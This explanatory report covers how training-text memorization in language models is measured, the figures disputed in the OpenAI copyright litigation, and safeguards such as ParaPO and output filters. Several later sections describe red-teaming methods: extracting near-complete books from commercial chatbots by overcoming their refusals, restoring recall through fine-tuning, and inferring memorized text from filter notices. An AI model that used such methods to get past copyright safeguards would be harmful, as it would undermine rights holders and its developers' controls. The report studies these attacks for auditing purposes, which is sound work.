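Suppose a tester has 19 controls and accepts a false-positive rate of 10%. Then $K$ is 2. If the three highest control scores are 0.004, 0.0007 and 0.0002, the threshold is the second-highest, 0.0007. A passage that scores 0.002 counts as memorized, and one that scores 0.0005 does not.

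This works because another unseen passage of the same kind as the 19 controls is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all are ranked by score. It scores above the second-highest control only if it ranks first or second, which has a probability of 2 in 20, or 10%. With 19 controls, the lowest false-positive rate the tester can guarantee is 5%, so a stricter test needs more controls.

The researchers applied this to OLMo 2 32B, using 5,000 passages from Wikipedia articles dated 2021 to 2023, which were in its training data, and 5,000 control passages from articles dated 2024. They set the threshold at the fifth-highest control score, for a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

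| Measure | 10-token continuations | 50-token continuations |
|---|---|---|
| Training passages completed by greedy decoding | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False-positive rate of the greedy test | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Probability threshold for a false-positive rate of 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
| Share memorized, after subtracting false positives | 1.06% | 2.64% |

For 10-token continuations, the apparent extraction rate was 7.54%, and the false-positive rate was about 24% of that. An auditor who tested only training text would have counted all the matches as memorized. The comparison does not show which matches were false. For 50-token continuations, only one control matched, and it contained older text.

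The last row reverses the order of the first. Short continuations are easier to complete but provide weaker evidence, so the model has to be almost certain of one before it counts as memorized. For long continuations, a probability of about one in 112,000 is enough. This is less than a hundredth of the threshold in the study of 200 books, so that study must have missed some memorized text.

The guarantee depends on the controls. Twelve of the 5,000 controls turned out to contain text from before the training cutoff, and most of these had very high scores, which pushed up the threshold. Removing them raised the estimated share memorized at the strictest setting from 0.44% to 3.06%, so a few bad controls can hide most of the memorization. The threshold can also be too low, causing the test to flag too much, if new Wikipedia articles cover subjects that are harder for an older model to predict.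 The researchers accept that matching can only be a best effort.

The false-positive rate is an average over all the control sets a tester might have drawn. With 5,000 controls and a target of 0.1%, the true rate would exceed the target for about 44% of these sets, but would exceed 0.18% for only 5%. The false-positive rate also applies to each passage separately, so someone who tests 5,000 unseen passages should expect about five false alarms.

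### Memorized but out of reach

A single book is not a random sample, so the conformal guarantee does not apply to it. Cooper and colleagues instead paired each of four books from Books3 with a newer book by the same author. For Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code*, they used his 2025 novel *The Secret of Secrets*. They removed passages in the newer books that quoted older sources, then used the highest remaining score, rounded up to a power of ten, as the threshold.

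For *The Da Vinci Code* and Llama 3.1 70B, the threshold was $10^{-21}$, equivalent to a probability of about 0.38 for each of the 50 tokens. By this standard, the model had memorized 68.5% of the book. The figure was 53.3% for *The Hunger Games*, 31.3% for *We Were Eight Years in Power* and almost nothing for Joseph Finder's *Killer Instinct*, although that book was also in the training data.

The evidence is weaker for passages just above the threshold, since it rests on one comparison book. But 55.6% of *The Da Vinci Code* still counted as memorized at a threshold 100,000 times higher.

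Most of this text would never appear in practice. A passage with a probability of $10^{-21}$ would need about $3 \times 10^{21}$ attempts to have a 95% chance of appearing. At 1,000 attempts a second, this would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. The researchers took 100,000 attempts per passage as a realistic limit. Within that limit, a passage needs a probability of at least 0.003% to have the same 95% chance.

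| Share of *The Da Vinci Code* | Exact | Including near-copies |
|---|---|---|
| Memorized | 68.5% | 51.5% |
| 95% likely to appear within 100,000 attempts | 12.3% | 18.7% |
| Among the 800 results of a beam search | 10.4% | 17.1% |
| First result of the beam search | 6.1% | 13.6% |

The memorized share is lower with near-copies only because that calculation gives a lower limit, and it misses many passages with tiny probabilities.

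So the model had memorized verbatim more than five times as much of the text as a user could realistically extract by sampling. Cooper and colleagues suggest calling text "extractably memorized" only if it passes the matched comparison and someone could also generate it within a realistic number of attempts. In a dispute, a finding that a model has memorized two-thirds of a novel does not mean that users can extract that much, and a developer's evidence that they can extract only an eighth does not show that the rest is absent from the model.

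An attacker could extract text that sampling would probably not produce within the 100,000-attempt limit. The beam search found exact text of this kind covering 1.8% of the book, using the equivalent of about 20 samples per passage. An attacker would still have to work out which of the 800 results was correct, unless the correct one came first.

### When a test finds nothing

A passage that scores below the threshold may still be memorized. The test controls how often it wrongly flags unseen text, but not how much memorized text it misses. A different prompt or decoding method may extract the missed text.

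Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prompts to nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. But some parts of *We Were Eight Years in Power* stayed below the 0.1% threshold for extraction at every prompt length.

Outsiders usually cannot run these tests on commercial chatbots because they cannot see the token probabilities. However, researchers have extracted books from them in other ways.

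### What developers report

Developers have the training data and the probabilities, but they mostly publish results from the simpler test. According to Cooper and colleagues, the release reports for Gemini 1.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3 all measure exact continuation, which is the standard measure for leading models. In the Gemma 3 report, near-copies were about 24 times as common as exact ones, but in OLMo 2 32B, allowing the same number of edits multiplied the greedy rate by only 2.7. A reader therefore cannot use one model's ratio to estimate another model's near-copy rate from its exact rate.

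The published rates are also averages over large samples, so they are insensitive to individual works. Google's test of VaultGemma, which found no memorization, used about one sample for every 13 million training tokens. If the samples were spread evenly, the chance that any came from a particular 100,000-token novel, present in a single copy, would be below 1%. The test could easily find nothing even if the model had memorized that novel completely.

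Hayes and colleagues point out that calculating a passage's exact probability takes no more computation than running the greedy test on it. With little extra work, a developer could also publish the share of passages that would appear within ten, 1,000 or 100,000 attempts, broken down by how many times the text was duplicated.

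## What chatbots reproduce in ordinary use

Extraction tests prompt a model to continue a known passage, which few chatbot users ever do. Finding out what users receive requires searching records of real conversations. Experts for both sides have searched such records in the New York copyright litigation against OpenAI. The plaintiffs are five groups of news publishers, including the *New York Times*, and a group of book authors.

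On 4 September 2026 the parties asked Judge Sidney Stein for summary judgment, which would settle central questions without a trial. He had not ruled by 2 November (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). The figures below are therefore one party's claims, taken from heavily redacted filings.

### Verbatim passages in 20 million conversations

OpenAI reports in its *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) that its expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for the publishers' articles and found 24 verbatim cases, or about 1,200 per billion conversations. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 770 to 1,800 per billion by chance alone, even if the sample was random.

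OpenAI also lists the rates that the publishers' experts found. OpenAI (2026) gives similar figures in its brief against the authors, who are suing over 212 books. The table gives every rate as OpenAI reports it.

| Works searched for | Expert working for | Rate | Cases per billion conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the publishers' articles | OpenAI | 0.00012% | 1,200 |
| *Times* and Daily News group | Publishers | 0.00011% | 1,100 |
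| Ziff Davis | Publishers | 0.00002% | 200 |
| Center for Investigative Reporting | Publishers | 0.000008% | 80 |
| The Intercept | Publishers | 0.000002% | 20 |
| The authors' books | OpenAI | 0.00007% | 700 |
| The authors' books | Authors | 0.00003% | 290 |

The rows are not strictly comparable. At the rate given for The Intercept, 20 million conversations would contain less than half a case, so its expert must have searched a larger set. The authors' figure comes from 31 cases in 108 million conversations. A publisher with more articles also has more chances of a match, and the *Times* alone is suing over about six million articles, according to PPC Land, a trade publication.

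The copied passages were short. According to OpenAI, the longest verbatim passages from news articles were 29 and 43 words. Of the 14 cases its expert found for the books, 12 involved passages of at most 32 words, and the other two involved passages of 67 and 122 words.

OpenAI's public brief in the news case does not give the matching rule, such as how many words had to match or whether one changed word ruled a passage out. This matters because near-copies can be much more common than exact ones, as they were for Gemma 3. The book search included near-verbatim passages. The publishers' brief uses a rule requiring a shared run of 16 words, but PPC Land describes it as a way to match articles to copies in the training data, not to chatbot answers.

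### The publishers' objections to the sample

The publishers dispute that the 20 million conversations are representative. In a July motion, News Plaintiffs (2026) say they first asked for 120 million, covering December 2022 to November 2024, and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million as an initial step. They allege that OpenAI then distorted the sample.

Their main complaint is that after the *Times* sued, OpenAI compressed tens of billions of conversations, which made them unsearchable, and destroyed billions more that users had deleted or chosen not to save. They allege that the deletions continued after Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to preserve the data. They also say OpenAI destroyed nearly all the logs from its API, the interface through which software developers use the models. People trying to read an article for free might be more likely than other users to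 delete the conversation. That is only a guess, but no one can rule it out from the surviving records.

The publishers also say that OpenAI replaced about 10% of the conversations selected for the sample. It replaced over a million because it had deleted the originals, and 731,402 because of a processing error. Together, these make up closer to 9% of the sample. The replacements probably did not change the overall rate much. Even if two million missing conversations had contained copied passages ten times as often as the rest, restoring them would roughly double the rate, to about 0.00023%.

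Redactions could have a larger effect, because they can hide a match in any conversation. OpenAI first delivered the sample with 19 billion redactions, and Judge Wang called it "unusable". A version with fewer redactions followed in January 2026, but News Plaintiffs say it still hid many of their names and web domains and hampered their searches. News articles contain many names, and redacting one in the middle of a copied sentence could make an exact search miss that sentence.

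The publishers want the judge to stop OpenAI from relying on the sample and to find that the full logs contain, or would have shown, "substantial and systematic" regurgitation. Such a finding would penalize OpenAI for its conduct without establishing the actual rate. According to the motion, OpenAI told the court that it could not readily search its logs, although by June 2023 it had a set of 78 million conversations with personal details removed. The motion also describes internal OpenAI tests of regurgitation, but most of the details are blacked out in the public version.

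OpenAI rejects these accusations. In its August reply, it accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’*, 2026). It considers the disputed conduct routine in heavily contested cases, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026).

The public record covers OpenAI's side more fully than the plaintiffs'. PPC Land reports that the publishers are holding back their summary-judgment arguments about OpenAI's outputs until the court decides the July motion. The book authors assert in their brief (Class Plaintiffs, 2026) that the models reproduce their books to users, but the supporting evidence is almost entirely redacted.

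### Text from the model and text from the web

A chatbot can also copy text that its model never memorized. Since early 2023 ChatGPT has been able to search the web and read pages before it answers. These pages become part of the model's input, and the model can copy from them as it can from text the user pastes in. A matching passage in a conversation log is therefore not enough to identify its source. However, the log may record a web search, and an article published after the model's training data ends cannot have come from its training.

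The news plaintiffs say the sample contains too few conversations that used web search. OpenAI says the search feature limits how many words an answer can take from any one source. It adds that it received only a short snippet from a search engine in over 96% of the cases where the publishers allege copying through web search.

The two routes may also differ legally. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, filed a brief supporting neither side. Rijo reports that the foundation thinks training the models was probably fair use, a legal exception to copyright, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not.

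The publishers' complaints about ChatGPT's answers cover close summaries as well as verbatim copying. OpenAI (2025) said in November that the publishers had conceded that more than 99.99% of the 20 million conversations were unrelated to those complaints. That leaves up to 2,000 conversations that might be related, compared with the 24 verbatim cases.

### What a rate per conversation depends on

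The rate combines how often users create an opportunity for copying with how often the chatbot then copies:

$$\text{rate} = q \times r$$

Here $q$ is the share of conversations in which the user asks for something that could bring out a protected passage, and $r$ is the chance that the chatbot then outputs one. OpenAI's figure for $qr$ is 1.2 per million. If one conversation in 1,000 creates an opportunity, the chatbot copies in 0.12% of those. If only one in 800,000 does, it copies in 96% of them. The measured rate would be the same in both cases, but someone deliberately seeking an article would have a much better chance in the second. The copied passages were short, which suggests that users were not routinely getting whole articles, but $q$ cannot be inferred from their length.

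The rate is also nearly useless for judging a single work. The publishers are suing over 10.8 million works, so the sample contains fewer than two conversations per work. For most articles, the sample probably contains no question that could have brought out the text. A model could have memorized such an article completely without any of the article's text appearing in these logs.

The result also depends on safeguards that change over time. OpenAI calls duplication one of the most significant causes of memorization and says it has removed duplicates since its work on GPT-2 in 2019. It began removing near-duplicates with GPT-3, and for later models it also looked for repeated phrases, such as passages often quoted in book reviews. It then trains the models to refuse requests for copyrighted text. The brief in the news case does not report how often the 24 copied passages occurred in the training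 data, so these figures cannot show whether duplication caused the remaining cases.

ChatGPT also checks its answers with a Bloom filter, a compact way to store a list of text sequences. The software converts each sequence on the list into a few positions in a long row of bits and switches those bits on. When the model generates a sequence, the software looks up its positions, and if any of those bits is off, the sequence is not on the list. The check is fast and never misses a listed sequence, but it can flag an unlisted one. Changing a word normally changes the positions, so a near-copy can get through.

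Checking output against all of its training data would be impractical, so OpenAI fills the list with sequences that its internal tests found more likely to be regurgitated. The filter will not block a passage that those tests missed.

Conversations from before the filter might show how much it helps. In March 2026 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million of them, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Together with the 20 million, these apparently make up the 108 million conversations that the experts searched. OpenAI counts 68 alleged cases of copied news text in the 108 million, or about 630 per billion, which is about half the rate in the 20 million, although most of the larger set predates the filter. This doesn't show that the filter increased copying, because the experts may have used different matching rules.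 The earlier conversations also seem to include none with web search, which may account for some of the copying in the later ones.

All these figures describe older products. The newest model in the litigation is GPT-4o mini, from 2024.

### Copying during everyday tasks

The litigation counts copies of particular news articles and books. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) covers copying from anywhere on the web. Aerni and colleagues gave the chatbots of the time harmless tasks, such as writing a letter or a tutorial, and measured how much of each answer consisted of runs of at least 50 characters that also appeared online.

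For some kinds of task, up to 15% of the chatbots' text consisted of runs of words that already existed online, a far higher share than in text people had written for the same tasks. In the worst cases, the whole answer already existed online. Prompts designed to discourage copying reduced it on average but did not reliably prevent the worst cases.

The 15% is consistent with OpenAI's 0.00012% because it is a share of text, not of conversations, and covers the whole web. A fifty-character match is only about eight or nine words long, so many matches will be stock phrases that nobody owns. Even so, users who never try to extract anything can receive copied wording, and the rates in the litigation leave out nearly all of it.

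### Prompts written for the litigation

The experts also ran tests with their own prompts, which removes the uncertainty about whether anyone asked for the text. OpenAI's two briefs report these results:

| Expert working for | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Prompts about 710 random articles, over 68,000 outputs | No regurgitation |
| OpenAI | Over 9,400 adversarial prompts about 19 articles | 2.3% of each article's text on average |
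| Publishers | Over 250 million prompts | Part of fewer than 2.6% of the articles, and on average under 4.4% of the text of each of those |
| Authors | Over 5.3 million prompts, mostly passages to be continued word for word | Longest continuous passage 1,899 words |

The first test is the closest to ordinary use, but it covered only 710 of 10.8 million works. Although it found no reproduction in those 710 random articles, the same prompts could still reproduce up to about 0.4% of all the works, or about 45,000. The test shows that the typical article is hard to obtain by asking about it, but it cannot rule out a minority that are easy to obtain, as we would expect heavily duplicated articles to be.

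Like the Books3 average, the 2.3% in the second test may hide large differences between articles. Reproducing 44% of one article and nothing from the other 18 would give the same figure. OpenAI's brief does not give results for individual articles.

Experts for the publishers (the *Times*, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis) tested far more articles. OpenAI objects that they used non-public models and API settings that ChatGPT users cannot choose, and that their prompts included titles, authors' names or parts of the articles. These are good reasons not to treat the results as typical of ordinary use, but they matter less for finding out what the models memorized. The percentages are small partly because the collection is so large. One percent of the *Times* articles alone would be about 60,000.

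The authors' longest passage came from George R.R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones*. OpenAI points out that it is only 0.62% of the book. But it is nearly 16 times as long as the longest book passage OpenAI's expert found in the 20 million conversations.

The *Times* attached examples of copied articles to its original complaint. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the court in March 2026 to make the newspaper hand over the prompts and outputs used to create the examples. Without the prompts, nobody can tell how much of each article the user had already supplied.

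## What deployed models reproduce when deliberately prompted

Experts in the New York litigation ran millions of prompts on OpenAI's models, but the public filings contain little more than summary figures. Independent researchers have published fuller results for several commercial systems. These tests are a better guide than base-model audits to what a determined user could extract, because commercial systems have safeguards that base models lack.

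### Which safeguards remove memorized text

A base model continues whatever text it receives. After developers train it on conversations, it tends to answer a prompt instead of continuing it. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Extracting books from production language models* that the standard extraction test is therefore generally ineffective on chatbots, although the models behind them still contain the memorized text. A low score on that test may mean only that the chatbot did not continue the prompt.

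| Safeguard | What it does | Effect on memorized text |
|---|---|---|
| Deduplication | Deletes copies before training | Prevents some memorization |
| Differential privacy or Goldfish loss | Limits what the model learns from a passage | Prevents some memorization |
| Conversational training | Teaches the model to answer, not continue | Mostly hides it |
| Refusal training | Teaches the model to decline requests for protected text | Hides it |
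| Training against regurgitation | Makes memorized wording less probable | Weakens some of it and hides the rest |
| Standing instructions | Tell the model not to copy | Hide it |
| Output filter | Blocks answers that match a protected text | Hides it |

An output filter can reveal what a model has memorized. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro often returned an empty answer with a notice that named a book and gave the position of the match. They infer that Google keeps copies of these books in the software that runs Gemini. Google might instead keep a more compact record, as OpenAI does with its Bloom filter. Either way, the filter presumably checks text that the model has already generated, so a blocked answer suggests that the model can produce the passage.

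### Training a model not to copy

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025), in *ParaPO*, tried to reduce copying directly, with a method called paraphrase preference optimization:

1. They gave a model the first 64 tokens of a million web documents and kept the 16,000 passages whose next 32 tokens it reproduced most closely.
2. A second model rewrote each passage in different words.
3. They trained the first model to prefer the paraphrase to the original.

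For an original $x$ and its paraphrase $y$, the training loss is

$$\ell(x, y) = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability under the model being trained, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under the same model before this training, $\beta$ is a scaling constant, and $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the paraphrase becomes more probable relative to the original. The developer doesn't need a list of texts to protect, because the aim is to discourage copying in general.

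The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B and for Tulu 3 8B, a conversational model built from it. A web or book passage counts as copied if more than half of the original continuation appears in the output in order, possibly with gaps. The creative-writing column shows the share of short runs of text (11-grams) that also occur in The Pile. The last column shows how often the model recited the opening of a public-domain book or poem on request.

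| Model | Web passages copied | Book passages copied | Overlap in creative writing | Famous texts recited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.4% | 15.6% | 17.3% | 26.5% |
| Llama with ParaPO | 21.6% | 1.6% | 12.9% | 1.5% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 19.9% | 1.2% | 8.7% | 28.0% |
| Tulu, instructed not to copy | 16.0% | 1.0% | 8.4% | 17.3% |
| Tulu with ParaPO | 15.7% | 0.0% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Tulu with switchable ParaPO, copying off | 7.6% | 0.6% | 6.3% | 10.5% |
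| Tulu with switchable ParaPO, copying on | 16.1% | 0.4% | 8.6% | 27.5% |

Conversational training alone cut book copying from 15.6% to 1.2%, although Tulu's developers were not specifically trying to prevent copying. ParaPO reduced copying further, but Tulu also lost most of its ability to recite famous texts, which users may legitimately ask it to do.

Chen and colleagues trained the switchable version to copy or paraphrase according to a setting in its standing instructions. It reproduced 10.5% of the famous texts with copying off and 27.5% with copying on. The parameters were the same in both cases, so the model still contained many of the texts it failed to reproduce with copying off. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model keeps its verbatim memory and learns when not to use it.

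However, besides teaching the model to decline, ParaPO weakened some of its memorization, if memorization is defined as unusually high probability. On web text that the researchers had not used in the training, the passages that had been most probable beforehand tended to lose the most probability. But the researchers tested only models with up to 8 billion parameters, and the tests did not include deliberate attempts to get around the training.

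Unlearning trains a model to give chosen texts a lower probability. Two versions cut Llama's copying from the chosen book collection to 0.4% or less. Copying from the web stayed at about 28%, and overlap in creative writing barely changed. Unlearning therefore helps only with texts the developer has identified.

### Extracting books from four commercial systems

Milad Nasr and colleagues extracted training text from ChatGPT in 2023, but Ahmed and colleagues report that the longest exact passage was only slightly over 4,000 characters. To find out whether commercial systems would output whole books, Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract 13 books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 in August and September 2025. Eleven were under copyright in the United States. The earlier study of open-weight models had found that Llama 3.1 70B had heavily memorized most of the 13.

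The researchers supplied a short passage from the opening of each book, and the system generated all the text that followed. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with a direct request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, which the researchers had to overcome.

An exact comparison would be too strict for a whole book, and a count of every short match would be too generous. Ahmed and colleagues therefore measured near-verbatim recall:

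1. A program finds the longest run of words that the output shares with the book. It then searches the text on either side in the same way until it finds no more matches.
2. It joins runs that are at most two words apart in both texts, then discards anything shorter than 20 words.
3. It joins the remaining passages if they are at most ten words apart, then discards anything shorter than 100 words.
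4. It adds up the matching words that remain and divides by the number of words in the book.

Suppose a system is asked to reproduce a 1,000-word story. Its output contains 80 correct words, one wrong word and 60 more correct words, then much later a separate run of 90 correct words. The program joins the first two runs into a 140-word passage and discards the run of 90 as too short, so recall is 14%. The measure can miss copying, including passages that appear in the wrong order. None of the news passages that OpenAI's expert found in ordinary conversations would be long enough to count under this measure.

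These are the results for the first Harry Potter novel:

| System | Near-verbatim recall | Longest near-verbatim passage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced at least 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*, and at least 32% of three other books. Most attempts across the four systems recovered 10% of the book or less. Even the 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok 3 reproduced was about 3,700 words.

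The companies do not disclose their training data, so the researchers inferred memorization from the length of the matches, because a system is very unlikely to produce 100 or more matching words of a novel by chance. As a check, they tried a novel published in July 2025, after the models' training data ended. No system continued its opening closely enough for the test to proceed.

Ahmed and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank the systems. They chose the settings for each system separately to extract as much as they could, and they mostly report the most successful run. Gemini's recall varied considerably with its settings, and the best settings for one book were not always the best for another.

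GPT-4.1 scored low on Harry Potter partly because it refused to continue at the end of the first chapter. The researchers recovered more text from it when they ran a more intensive test that started separately at each chapter. They recovered none of *A Game of Thrones* in the main test, whereas the book authors' expert in the litigation obtained a long passage of it from OpenAI's models. The expert used older models and far more prompts, so the two results don't conflict. An unsuccessful attack is weak evidence that a model has not memorized a book, because the safeguards may have worked or the attack may have been poor.

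The costs in the table cover only the final run, not the trial runs or the work of overcoming refusals. Cost and effort may matter in court. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, expect that courts applying current American law will treat a model as containing a copy of a work only if extracting it is straightforward. Lemley has represented defendants in several AI copyright cases. Under such a rule, a court might view a direct request to Gemini that cost $2.44 differently from a $120 run on Claude that first required overcoming refusals.

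Near-verbatim recall also excludes close imitation. All four systems generated text that repeated characters, plot elements and themes in different wording. Copyright law may also cover such imitation, but the researchers did not measure how much of it the systems produced.

The researchers notified the four companies on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. The attack still worked on some of the systems at the end of that period. All four models date from 2025, and a search found no comparable published test of current models. Newer models may have better safeguards, but they may also have memorized more, so the 2025 figures are not a reliable guide to how much current models reproduce.

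### An upper limit on extraction through an API

A successful attack gives a lower limit on what a system will reproduce. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) estimates an upper limit on what someone could extract from a model through an API. A system has $b$ bits of protection for passages of $l$ tokens if the best possible attacker would need at least $2^b$ attempts on average to extract even the most exposed protected passage.

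They estimate $b$ from the rank of each correct token among all the tokens that the model could generate next. If the correct token ranks third, two others are at least as probable, so its probability cannot exceed one third. The sampling settings that an API offers can change the probabilities but not the order. For a passage whose correct tokens have ranks $r_1, \dots, r_l$, the probability of generating it in one attempt is therefore at most

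$$\prod_{t=1}^{l} \frac{1}{r_t}$$

Suppose that in a 50-token passage, 47 of the correct tokens rank first, two rank second and one ranks fourth. The limit is $1/(2 \times 2 \times 4)$, or one in 16, which gives four bits of protection. The greedy test would record a failure, but an ideal attacker could succeed in 16 attempts on average. A real attacker would do worse, because choosing the ideal settings requires knowing the ranks in advance.

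The estimate assumes that the attacker prompts the model with the text just before the passage. Another prompt might work better, so the estimate is not an upper limit for every attack. However, in a trial with emails and a fine-tuned GPT-2, an automated search for better prompts barely improved on prompting with 50 tokens of the original text.

The researchers applied their estimate to passages from books, using open models that they ran themselves. By their estimate, Llama 3.1 8B could reproduce about 20% of the passages within $2^{32}$ (4.3 billion) attempts. The share was 0.4% for Tulu 3 with ParaPO, and fell to 0.03% when they also assumed an API that restricted access to token probabilities. Combining training with access limits therefore works better than training alone. But 4.3 billion is an extreme number of attempts, about 43,000 times what Cooper and colleagues treat as realistic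 for a single passage.

Getting a model to reproduce any one of many protected passages is easier than getting it to reproduce a particular one. If a system protects a million passages at 32 bits each, the guaranteed number of attempts before any of them appears falls to $2^{32}$ divided by a million, or about 4,300. This is a worst case, since a single prompt is unlikely to suit all million passages equally well. Still, a developer protecting a large collection needs much stronger protection for each passage.

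The measurements do not show how much protection any live commercial API provides. Outsiders would struggle to calculate this because they would need the ranks of the correct tokens. The paper lists GPT-5's API as offering neither token probabilities nor control over sampling, while the APIs for GPT-4 and Gemini gave the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens.

### One model before and after its safeguards

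The most direct way to check an audit would be to test a company's base model and then attack the finished product. A search found no published study that did both. Outsiders cannot easily run both tests because companies rarely release the base versions of their commercial models.

The closest comparison uses Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in both a base and a conversational version. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reports that fine-tuning a finished model can restore its recall of books, even books not in the fine-tuning data. The table shows how much of each test book the three versions of Llama reproduced, using the paper's own measure.

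| Version of Llama 3.1 405B | Share of a book covered |
|---|---|
| Base | Up to 92.0% |
| Conversational | 10.5% to 24.5% |
| Conversational, then fine-tuned | 49.7% to 80.3% |

The conversational model reproduced far less in this test than the base model did, but an audit of the conversational model alone would have missed text that someone could obtain by fine-tuning it. The company that sells a model may control who can fine-tune it, but anyone with enough computing power can fine-tune an open-weight model.

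The percentages are doubtful. Cooper (2026) argues in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that the measure is invalid because it counts matches as short as five words, whereas researchers normally require about 37. The testers also generated 100 outputs for every excerpt, or roughly 100 times as much text as the book contains, which gave common phrases many chances to match. The prompts described the excerpts in detail and may have given away some of the wording.

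Cooper, who worked on the rival measure of near-verbatim recall, also objects that *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* lacks negative controls. A version of the paper does report two, which compare the test books with unrelated books and with outputs generated for those unrelated books. The level of chance matches it reports is well below its results. Such controls can account for common phrases, but probably not for wording from a book that the book's own prompt reveals.

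Both sides accept the longest matches as genuine. The base version of Llama reproduced up to 2,680 consecutive words, and some fine-tuned commercial models produced exact passages of more than 460 words. Cooper also agrees that fine-tuning can bring out text memorized in earlier training. The evidence for this is good, but how much of each book fine-tuning brings out is uncertain.

### Why audits err in both directions

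The standard audit differs from an attack on a deployed model in several ways, and some increase measured reproduction while others reduce it.

| Feature of the audit | Likely error as a guide to deployed output | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tests the base model | Too high | Book copying fell from 15.6% in Llama 3.1 8B to 1.2% in Tulu 3 |
| Supplies the real text before every passage | Too high for a user without the book | Most attempts to extract books from commercial systems recovered 10% or less |
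| Counts memorized text that is too improbable to appear | Too high | Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% was extractable within 100,000 attempts per passage |
| Makes one greedy attempt and requires an exact match | Too low | Allowing for sampling and small differences roughly quadrupled the rate for OLMo 2 32B |
| Starts from a limited number of places | Too low | GPT-4.1 gave up more text when the test began at every chapter |
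| Makes no effort to overcome refusals, if it tests a chatbot | Too low | Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused at first but eventually reproduced nearly all of four books |

The evidence for the second row is indirect, because safeguards also reduced what the researchers recovered.

A base-model audit that reports a 1% extraction rate could overstate or understate how much text a chatbot reproduces, depending on who is using it. Someone who asks about a novel in passing will probably see much less of it than the audit suggests, while someone who already has part of the text, can make thousands of attempts and knows how to get past refusals may obtain much more.

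Whether a model scores zero for copying depends on the test. Chen and colleagues recorded 0.0% copying of book passages for Tulu 3 with ParaPO, while Liu, Evans and Xiong estimated that an ideal attacker could extract 0.4% of passages from the same book collection. The first test accepted loose matches but used one fixed prompt length, whereas the second required exact matches and allowed billions of attempts. A developer could accurately report only the first result, but a reader might wrongly conclude that nobody could extract any of the books.

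An audit can still help researchers choose what to attack. Ahmed and colleagues picked most of their books because Llama, an open-weight model, had memorized them, and they could extract some of those books almost completely from a commercial system. Most attempts recovered little, however. They also didn't test a comparison group of books that Llama had barely memorized, so it is unclear how much the audit improved their chances.

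### Missing copy counts

None of these attacks shows how many copies of a book must be in a commercial model's training data before a user can extract its text. The companies do not publish this data, so outsiders cannot count the copies, let alone the near-duplicates and quotations, and have to rely on indirect evidence.

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* used popularity as one substitute for the number of copies in the training data. Among its 81 test books, those with more ratings on the review site Goodreads tended to have higher recall, with a rank correlation of 0.70. This matches the pattern in open-weight models, but ratings don't measure how many copies any model trained on, and the recall figures come from the disputed five-word measure.

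The researchers also searched two public web datasets, totalling more than 8 trillion tokens, for the 50 longest passages extracted from each book. When they required identical text, they found no copy of about 90% of the passages longer than 150 words. When they ignored capital letters and punctuation, that share fell to about 13%, so most of these passages appeared to have at least one copy on the web.

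The paper treats the missing passages as circumstantial evidence that the models trained on complete books. It also reports that 80 of the 81 books appear in Books3 or Library Genesis, two pirated collections. But neither web dataset is the commercial models' actual training data, and a book's presence in a pirated collection doesn't show how many times a company used it. Outsiders can show that Claude 3.7 Sonnet will output nearly all of *1984*, but they can't tell how many copies it trained on.
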